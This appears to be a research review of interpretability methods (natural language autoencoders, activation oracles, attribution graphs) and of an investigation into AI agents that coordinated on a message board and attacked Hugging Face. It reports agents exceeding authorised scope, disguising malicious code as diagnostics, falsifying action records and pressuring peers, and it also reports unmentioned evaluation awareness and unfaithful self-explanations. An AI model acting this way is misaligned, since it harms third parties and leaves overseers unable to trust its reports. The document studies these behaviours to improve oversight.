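Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for kidney function and one for the medical topic. It is (0.6, 0.8) for a patient with poor kidney function and (−0.6, 0.8) for a patient with normal kidney function, so the average is (0, 0.8). Guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.6² = 0.36 for each patient. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), each squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and the variance explained is 1 − 0.08/0.36 ≈ 0.78.

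A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the target model writes nonsense, because it has never received a mid-network activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore warm-started both copies. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. They then trained the copies on pairs of activations and lists. Variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after joint training.

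The warm start trains the verbalizer on lists that Claude produced from the text without seeing any activations, which teaches it to write as if it were reporting a model's thoughts. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

### Checking descriptions by other methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its activation at the line break kept mentioning a rabbit. This suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference between them to the original activation.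 When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and most lines ended in "mouse" or "house". However, the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the verses were garbled.

This is good evidence that the activation at the line break affects the rhyme, but weaker evidence that the description is accurate. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may just have made that word more likely. Both versions of the description also contained made-up details, including a line about a white jacket. These would largely cancel out when one version's vector was subtracted from the other's, so the edit tested only the words that the researchers had changed. When they instead replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked on the smaller Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier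 research had located the planning.

Another experiment avoided the problem with "mouse". A system prompt contained a scoring rule that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the resulting vector, which produced odd answers more often than a random vector did. They concluded that the description had captured the model's belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and acts like a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The activation would still influence the choice, but it might represent the instructions or a leaning toward some output rather than a belief. The effect is also fragile, since the researchers could not reproduce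 the original behavior through Anthropic's public interface.

In a third case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that answer instead of using the tool's. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it contributed more to the final answer than the tool's result did.

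The graph supports the account of where 491 came from. The descriptions also referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but the graph doesn't test this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model was registering the discrepancy there rather than planning to deceive, because earlier descriptions didn't mention deception. That interpretation is reasonable, but the descriptions are the only evidence for it.

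### Evaluation awareness

Models sometimes recognize that researchers are testing them, which is known as evaluation awareness. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use and may not mention the suspicion. To look for unmentioned suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A grading model flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test.

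On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had flags. On 7 of those 10, the model never voiced suspicion in its own text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives figures of 16% for a test of destructive behavior while coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for real conversations with users.

These percentages are hard to interpret because a transcript is flagged if even one of its 50 descriptions refers to a test. If one description in a thousand did so by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would be flagged. The researchers estimated their noise level from 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, 2 of which were flagged. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% may be no different from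 ordinary use. A result of 26% is harder to attribute to noise. Even so, the researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons, and they don't treat it as the share of cases in which the model believed it was in a test.

Those comparisons mostly came out as expected. Steering the model toward evaluation awareness made flags more common on all six evaluations where the researchers tried it, and steering the other way made them rarer. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, flags became rarer or stayed level, although several differences were within noise. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to these changes in the same way. One flagged description reads "Consistent with swebench task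 format", which could just mean that the model recognized a familiar kind of problem.

On a blackmail test similar to the one that Macar and colleagues used, by contrast, the model's own text revealed suspicion more often than the descriptions did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to sampling, since a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the short passage where the model states its suspicion. But they also found that descriptions of tokens right next to that passage did not mention a test. The verbalizer can therefore miss something the model is writing at that moment, so descriptions with no sign of suspicion are poor evidence that the model had none.

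### Why a false sentence can improve the reconstruction

In the earlier example with the two-number activation (0.6, 0.8), suppose the patient has poor kidneys but has never had dialysis. If the verbalizer writes "a medical question", the reconstructor might return (0, 1), for a squared error of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. If it writes "a dialysis patient", the reconstructor might return (0.8, 0.6), for an error of only 0.08. The second description is false but scores better because dialysis patients also have poor kidneys and produce similar activations. The true description "a patient with poor kidneys" might score just as well, but the loss would not favor it over the false one.

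*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a description that identifies an activation is also reliable in its details. The experiment used a released reconstructor in place of a human reader and gave it access to the original activation. The right description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then made false versions of the right description by changing a single claim to something absent from the conversation. The original beat these 60.2% of the time, which could be chance, since guessing would give 50% and the standard error over 35 cases was 6.7 points.

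The test treats the verbalizer's own description as the true account. Such descriptions usually contain unsupported claims, so the test probably compared a flawed description with a slightly worse one. A person could also catch these particular errors by reading the transcript. The finding matters more for claims that can't be checked against the transcript, such as what the model intended, but the experiment did not include any.

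The loss can also fail to reward a true and informative sentence. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation that is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). If a description correctly narrows these four possibilities to the first two, their average is still (0, 0), so the reconstructor can do no better than before and the verbalizer gets no reward for the information.

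### How much verbalizers confabulate

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text, where errors are easiest to establish. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims from each description and compared them with the text. Claims about themes were more often correct than claims about details, and most false claims were related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in descriptions of neighboring tokens.

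When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Among false claims, removing a related one did more damage than removing an unrelated one, as the dialysis example would suggest. The rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat with further training, although the researchers had thought these differences might cause it to fall.

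Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96 between variance explained and a confabulation index. Half of that index counts writing defects, such as repetition and unfinished sentences, so the correlations don't reflect false content alone. Any two quantities that both rise during training will also be correlated. Still, the share of unsupported claims also rose, so the flat confabulation rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in Claude models doesn't hold for every model.

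Lek and colleagues also tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A separate language model tried to answer questions about the source text using only the autoencoder's description, and to pick the text's real continuation from ten options. Another judge checked the description's claims against the source text.

| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
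|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The same descriptions were highly informative and mostly unsupported. A correct claim about what the model was about to write could count as unsupported if the earlier text didn't imply it, so the last column doesn't measure how often claims were false. But many of the unsupported claims were invented. One source gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the sentence was about someone's real name, but offered "Kristopher Ellis" and two other wrong names.

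Anthropic advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings with independent methods, advice that fits the error rates. But themes are also what a language model could guess most easily from the prompt alone, so claims about them may be the most reliable and still tell us the least about how the model being studied processed the prompt.

Researchers have also proposed changes to the training. In Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA, the reconstructor gets a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. A description that rules out half the possibilities is then useful, because it helps the reconstructor choose between candidates near the noisy copy. On three open models, this limited the growth of confabulation while keeping much of the gain in information. Lek and colleagues warn, however, that it can still reward unsupported wording. *Faithful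 Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes training verbalizers on preferences between descriptions.

### Reasoning that the verbalizer supplies

A confabulated name is easy to catch if the source text is available, but confabulated reasoning is harder, especially when it is sound. Researchers tested for it with about 900 competition math problems for school students, which the target models had to answer without first writing out any working. An oracle for Qwen3-8B, given the model's activations from the problem text, could reliably produce clear solutions that led to the right answer. The oracle seemed to do so just as often when Qwen3-8B had got the problem badly wrong.

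The oracle had probably recovered the problem from the activations and solved it itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and describes it as a major frustration in evaluating oracles. If the clinic asked an oracle why its model chose B, the oracle could recover the sentence about the kidneys and supply the pharmacology from its own training. Its answer would be medically sound even if the model had simply followed the senior doctor.

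When the researchers didn't give the oracle the activations from the problem text, it sometimes solved a different problem. One question was about a bucket that holds 10 gallons and loses 2 gallons every 10 minutes. The oracle described calculating how long it takes to fill 4 liters at 2 liters per 10 minutes.

The same researchers tested three of the released autoencoders and found that their descriptions rarely resembled a solution. Gemma-3-27B solved 45 of the easier problems. The descriptions of its activations mentioned its answer for 84% of these, but made clear which number was the answer for only 42%, and 16% of the descriptions resembled a chain of reasoning. The autoencoders were also too imprecise to capture small differences. When only one number in a problem changed, guessing the average activation was more accurate than any of the three reconstructions, so the variance explained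 was below zero.

The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statements, without seeing the activations. For each problem, the best of ten invented descriptions led to a reconstruction about as accurate as the one from the real description. A single invented description usually did worse, and picking the best one requires comparing the reconstructions with the activation. Still, a low loss doesn't establish that the writer read anything from the activation that wasn't already in the prompt. The result may not hold for the larger Claude autoencoders, which the researchers didn't test.

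### Blind spots and confidence

Oracles can also fail to report what an activation contains. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five words secret, then tested how often differently trained oracles named the secret word. An oracle trained on activations from the original Qwen3-8B named it in 94% of tests. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it in 71%, and those trained on a copy with the same secret named it in only 35%.

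These figures come from copies that gave hints about the word and had no ordinary conversations mixed into their training. With copies that refused to discuss the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller. A probe could still recover the word from inside an oracle that failed to name it, so the information had reached the oracle but was lost before it answered. This probably happened because the secret was present in all of the oracle's training activations, so it never helped the oracle tell them apart, and the oracle could ignore it without doing worse in training. Training an oracle on the model being audited may therefore make it miss whatever that model always represents.

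An oracle's wording doesn't show whether it is guessing. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested ways to measure confidence on four oracles and 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The researchers asked the oracle to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100. They also sampled twenty answers and measured how often the most common one appeared. In a third method, which they call forced choice, they scored all 20 candidate words directly and took the most probable.

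In the last three columns below, AUC measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is again chance.

| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | AUC, stated number | AUC, agreement | AUC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.516 | 0.829 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.404 | 0.851 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.500 | 0.724 | 0.922 |
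| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.531 | 0.887 | 0.959 |

The oracles' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B's stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Agreement between sampled answers was a much better guide. In one example where the secret word was "blue", the oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

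The higher accuracy under forced choice shows that the oracles could extract more information than their free answers contained. Most wrong free answers were generic, such as "secret" or "password", and named none of the 20 words. Guessing can't explain the results. Apart from the activations, the oracle's input was the same for every secret word, so no method that ignored the activations could have been right more than 5% of the time.

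A forced-choice question works only if the right answer is among the options. The clinic could have an oracle choose between "kidney function" and "the senior doctor's preference" as the reason for B, but the oracle would pick one of them even if the model had chosen B because it was named last. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. To reduce the effect of option order, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment" in both orders.

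### A private code between verbalizer and reconstructor

Denamganaï points out that an autoencoder's verbalizer and reconstructor are a sender and a receiver, with the description as their message. Training rewards them for succeeding at a shared task, just as it rewards the networks in the clinical game, where x can come to mean poor kidneys. English words could acquire new meanings in the same way. The verbalizer might begin its descriptions with a particular phrase whenever the kidneys are poor, and the reconstructor would learn what the phrase meant. Andreas and colleagues judged a translation by the belief it would give a listener, but the reconstruction loss doesn't measure what a human reader would believe.

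In some early runs without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the descriptions degenerate into garbled text while variance explained went up. They now use a warm start and a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it learned from it.

Neither measure rules out a code hidden in readable English, so they also ran a paraphrase test. They reworded the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French, and gave the results to the reconstructor. If the pair relied on exact wording or order, variance explained should have dropped sharply, but it dropped only a little, and the drop did not grow over training. Denamganaï had a separate model rewrite the descriptions, which did 2.1% as much damage as replacing each one with another activation's description.

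These results are good evidence against a code in the wording, at least in the autoencoders tested so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would produce such a code. Another of their rewrites removed contradictory claims and substantially lowered the variance explained. They attribute the drop to lost information, which means that the contradictory claims were helping the reconstructor.

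A paraphrase test cannot detect a code that lies in the choice of claims. If "dialysis patient" has come to stand for "poor kidneys", the paraphrase "someone who relies on a dialysis machine" preserves the code, and the reconstructor does as well as before. The clinic would still read a clear but false statement that the patient was on dialysis.

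## Reading agents' messages alongside their private reasoning

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the task and could run it again with one thing changed. After a real incident, they may have only the records it left behind. In early July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program through a specific flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some with impossible tasks found they could leave messages in a software store that all the agents used. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets.

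OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), relies mainly on a copy of the main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. Other agents saw only what an agent posted, so the investigators could compare its messages to them with its private reasoning.

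### What each record established

The messages showed how the agents organized themselves. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188, not counting files. For the week of the attack, the investigators' search patterns picked out about 19,000 questions and requests, 6,700 reports of results and 3,800 coordinating messages, such as claims to a task or calls to stop. One agent, PHASEONE[big], sent an estimated 10% of all assignments while it was active. ("[big]" replaces a redacted part of its name.) The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators worked them out from clock readings the agents had come across, and sometimes from the time of an agent's first message.

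The investigators used the chains of thought to learn why agents joined the attack, which counting assignments doesn't explain. They had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason they found. One agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the test's automated scorer, or getting access to it | 97 |
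| Finding task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The chains of thought suggest that most attackers had their own reasons, though someone who had read only the board might have concluded from all the assignments that most were following orders. But the investigators didn't have time to check the tags carefully, and an assignment may have swayed agents that never mentioned it, as in the hint tests.

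The chains of thought also showed that agents recognized the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged the same limit but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found many such statements and no agent that considered the attack an intended part of the test. The sample was too small to estimate what share of the 700 attackers knew this.

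The agents had little apparent reason to disguise these thoughts. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions to check how they had obtained the flag, but they seemed to assume that it wouldn't read their reasoning. A search of all the transcripts found no agent planning to manipulate its chain of thought to fool the scorer. This makes deliberate deception in the chains of thought less likely, though they may still omit some of the agents' reasoning.

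### Where the records agree and differ

To match messages to the transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for the action that produced each one. It found the action for 93 messages, and for six others it identified the sender but not the action. So for most messages, an investigator could read the sender's private reasoning from when it wrote the message.

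Sometimes agents' messages are consistent with their private reasoning. One agent found email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. In its chain of thought, it worried that this might count as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). It asked the board for "team_CONSENT_or_VETO". Another agent reasoned that such an email would probably be unwanted contact or social engineering, and posted a veto. The first agent then wrote, "Clear VETO, do not email."

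This looks like positive listening, but the first agent already had doubts, and only a rerun with a different reply could show whether the veto stopped that agent. The veto also does not show that its sender respected limits in general, because it came from 38148C, apparently the same agent that had found the first working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the board.

In other cases, an agent's reasoning casts doubt on its message. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. One agent considered whether to verify a signature, noted that the message seemed to come from an agent called FreshX, and went ahead. It then told the board that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorization. The agent had apparently not checked the signature, but someone who read only the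 board could take its post as evidence that the signing system worked.

Agents also wrote text for people outside the board. One submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and described the code as temporary diagnostics. This description conflicts with the agent's actions in the transcript, and Wijk and colleagues infer that the agent chose the wording to look innocuous.

More often, one record supplies something the other lacks. The first message on the board was a prefix followed by HELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA. The sender's transcript shows what "no consumer" meant. The agent had concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded the flaw's output and no other part of the code used it.

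The reasoning can also correct inferences drawn from the order of the messages. On July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board and announced it. A second agent did the same about five hours later. The investigators believe the second agent had the idea independently rather than copying the first, because its chain of thought described the mailbox as a new convention that it might introduce. Later, another agent looked at a mailbox and explicitly decided to copy the practice.

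Messages can also reveal errors in an agent's private reasoning. PHASEONE10841 sent the first message on the main board and later reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. The order of the posts suggests that PHASEONE10841 had inspired many of the others. Its chain of thought may accurately record what it believed, even though that belief was mistaken.

Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent that had lost part of its memory when its working environment reset. The agent later wrote that it was seeing messages of its own on the board that it did not remember sending. It could only have guessed if someone had asked why it sent them.

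### Messages that press other agents to act

An agent's message to a peer can convey information, but its purpose may be to get the peer to do something. PHASEONE[big] assigned several agents to recruit others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but would reveal something useful to everyone else. The recruiters looked mainly for agents with little computing budget left.

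KAM1196A agreed to one of these experiments, reasoning, "We should obey collective." Later it tried to delay the experiment by two hours. A recruiter, ARVO36861B, urged it to keep its promise. The recruiter argued that KAM1196A had nothing to lose because it was "poisoned", meaning it had already seen a flag obtained by cheating, and that the result would save hundreds of other agents. In its chain of thought, KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget. It weighed this against fairness and the value of the result to others, and concluded, "We'll honor."

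The recruiter's argument was wrong because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how agents had obtained their flags. A poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had seen. The recruiter may have believed its claim, since the whole board shared the mistake. But it was also trying to get a volunteer, so it had a reason to make the claim either way. The message is better evidence of what the recruiter was trying to achieve than of what it believed. To learn what it believed, we would look at its chain of thought.

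The recruiter's points reappear in KAM1196A's reasoning, which suggests that it considered them. But they may not have changed its decision, because it had promised to take part before it received the message. Wijk and colleagues pieced the recruiter's message together from two fragments, and they could not confirm that KAM1196A ran the experiment.

The messages may have mattered more to EARLY[big], which still had a very large budget. It worried that ending its run would forfeit its chance to complete its own task. Other agents told it to go ahead at once. It then reasoned that its prospects might already be close to zero, and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Someone reading only the board would see an agent following an instruction and miss the objection it first had to overcome, which appears in its chain of thought.

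An agent can word a message as a request for permission while leaving other agents almost no time to object. One agent proposed a risky step and said it would proceed unless another agent vetoed it. It waited about 40 seconds, noted that there was no veto, and went ahead.

### Abbreviated English and the PHASEONE mistake

The agents wrote their messages as directory names, which limited how long each message could be. Most messages were English words and technical abbreviations joined by underscores. They began with "zz" because the agents' usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top. The agents also gave familiar words meanings of their own. "Lane" meant a share of the work, and "oracle" seems to have meant the information gained from an experiment.

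David Rein, a METR staff member who did not work on the report, said the agents had developed their "own dialect", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The comparison is apt because a reader of the board could start from ordinary English, unlike someone decoding a language that agents learned from scratch. The risk is that the reader accepts the first meaning a familiar word suggests without testing it.

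This happened to the investigators with the word PHASEONE. The agents often wrote about teams, owners, deadlines and phases, and the investigators at first took PHASEONE for a phase of one of the large joint projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually short for PHASEONE[big]. The name came from PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer, the program in the agent's task.

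Mistaking an agent's name for a stage of a plan changes who seems to be in charge. One message begins ASSIGN_PHASEONE[big]_TO51757. This could mean that agent 51757 has a job in the first phase of some plan, or that an agent called PHASEONE is giving 51757 the job. A reader who always took PHASEONE for a phase would miss the board's most active early coordinator.

The investigators needed context from the transcripts to understand the board. On their second visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, and when they sampled 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to the agents that wrote them. The larger set they received on the third visit let them trace nearly any message, which made them more confident that each name usually belonged to one agent. The agents often understood very terse messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because they were copies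 of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, a background that human readers don't share.

### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol, and nearly all the others ran on an internal research model. The AI readers searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behavior, selected passages for the investigators to inspect, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

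The AI readers made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another confabulated differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described the malicious code labeled as diagnostics without making clear that the agent had acted deceptively. A second then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Semafor compared this to excusing a bank robber because his fellow robbers had approved the job. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in an interview for The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

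This bias matters most for questions about motive. The counts of reasons for joining the attack depend on what the agents wrote and on how an AI reader interpreted it, and there are no known correct answers to check either step against. The reconstruction of times also relied heavily on AI agents, but it was easier to check. The investigators hid known clock readings and tested how well they could estimate them from nearby ones. The median error over about 139,000 such tests was 12 seconds, although estimates for stretches with few clock readings could be off by hours.

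Searching for a list of behaviors also finds mainly the behaviors someone thought to look for. Sloan points out in *Digital pantograph* that people who read documents themselves think of new questions, whereas a language model answers the questions it is given. An early search for deception did not reveal that agents had falsified some of their recorded actions, which the investigators discovered only in follow-up work.

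They noticed no case of Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have detected one. They could not have read everything by hand in the time they had. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that researchers have no good approaches for understanding what such large groups of agents are doing and why.

### What the records leave out

The copy of the board covered only the main place where agents exchanged messages. OpenAI estimated that the copy held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the software store, but agents also used outside services. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* describes another record, nearly one million shortened web links that the agents created between July 9 and 13. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts, too, were incomplete, capturing a little over 90% of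 the agents' activity on the board. If an agent doesn't mention something in the surviving text, that is therefore weak evidence that the agent never considered it.

The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages from the chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 raw passages in the public one. The rest are paraphrased, with the investigators' uncertain interpretations marked. One passage about helping peers seems to appear twice, paraphrased differently each time. Both versions describe the agent's act as altruistic, but a reader can't tell whether the agent used that word.

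The investigators also could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. This meant they could not replace a recruiter's message to see whether the recruit still agreed, or resample a chain of thought to see which sentences mattered. The report describes no analysis of activations either. It therefore can't establish whether an agent that wrote about helping its peers had internal states that matched those words, or whether those states affected what it did.

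Future assessments may include such evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations would examine its models. One of them, Goodfire, plans to use its tools for studying models' internals. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI will control much of the assessors' access, and that Goodfire's terms of access are the vaguest of the four.

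## Checking one kind of evidence against another

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports both activations and an explanation for a much simpler event than the Hugging Face attack, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The Anthropic researchers used the model's activations to trace how it reached 95 and also asked it how it had done so, and its explanation did not match the trace.

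### How the model added 36 and 59

The trace is an attribution graph. To draw one, the researchers trained a replacement model, which uses 30 million features to imitate the original's multi-layer perceptrons. Each feature is active on few inputs, so people can often label it by looking at those inputs. The graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how strongly each promoted the others. The researchers then removed weak links and grouped related features by hand.

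For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel routes. One estimates the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

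The reply shows that the model can describe the method taught in schools, but it is poor evidence that the model used it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of calculating them. The graph is better evidence of the method the model used. The researchers also drew a second graph, for the 95 the model gave in the conversation, to check whether it had used a different method there, and found the same features.

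A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues use it to form hypotheses, which they test on the original model. They tested the last-digit feature on a journal citation, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the model was in effect adding 36 and 59 again. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses the feature to find the last digit.

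The graph is far from complete. It keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain why attention moved the information it did. It also contains "error nodes", which stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic acknowledges that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation.

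The graph is therefore better evidence that the model used the routes shown than that it didn't carry the 1. The researchers had the same problem when they looked for signs that the model plans its rhymes. *Planning or Improvisation* (2026), a re-test on open models, points out that they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems. In the other poems, either the replacement model lacked the right features or the model hadn't planned. The model might likewise have carried the 1 in a step missing from the graph, but the two routes shown are enough to produce 95 without it.

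Explanations and activations can also agree. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the case of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered visual disturbances, and its explanation was that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before the answer, although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. The explanation therefore named a diagnosis that had affected the answer, though it left out many other features in the graph.

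### Taking one kind of evidence for another

People who accept the model's story about carrying the 1 treat an explanation as a record of the process. They can make similar mistakes with messages and activations.

| What the researcher has | What people take it for | A case where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| The content of a message | The sender's reasoning | An agent in the Hugging Face attack announced that it had signed authorization, but it had apparently not checked the signature |
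| Information that a probe can decode | Information that the model used | Probes could identify the answer a hint favored even when the model had ignored the hint |
| A fluent explanation | The process behind the answer | Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 |
| A verbalizer's description | The target model's own thought | An activation oracle gave sound solutions to math problems that the target model had got badly wrong |

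The case in the second row comes from Mirtaheri and Belkin's *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026). They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then trained probes to identify the hinted option from the activations at the end of the written reasoning. For Qwen and Gemma models, the probes were right more than 86% of the time in every setting, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Accuracy was also high when the model's final answer didn't follow the hint. In one set of tests on Qwen, probe accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to 25% (the rate expected from guessing) halfway through, and rose to 95% at the end.

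Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. It may, but a model could also return to a hint to reject it.

An explanation can also describe a calculation that researchers can't find in the activations. Anthropic reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, as its written reasoning implied. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards and made up an intermediate value that would lead to that answer.

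### Where the labels come from

Attribution graphs take hours of human work per prompt, so other researchers have tried to train classifiers to recognize unfaithful explanations from activations. These classifiers need labeled examples, and the source of the labels determines what a classifier's success means. A check is circular if the label comes from the evidence the researcher is trying to validate.

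Mirtaheri and Belkin took their labels from the models' answers. They asked each question once without a hint, then once for each option with a hint pointing to it. A response was "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer, "aligned" if the hint matched the answer it had already given, and "resistant" if it kept its own answer against the hint. They used a keyword search to drop reasoning that mentioned the hint. Neither the wording of an explanation nor the activations decided whether a response was motivated or aligned, so this check isn't circular.

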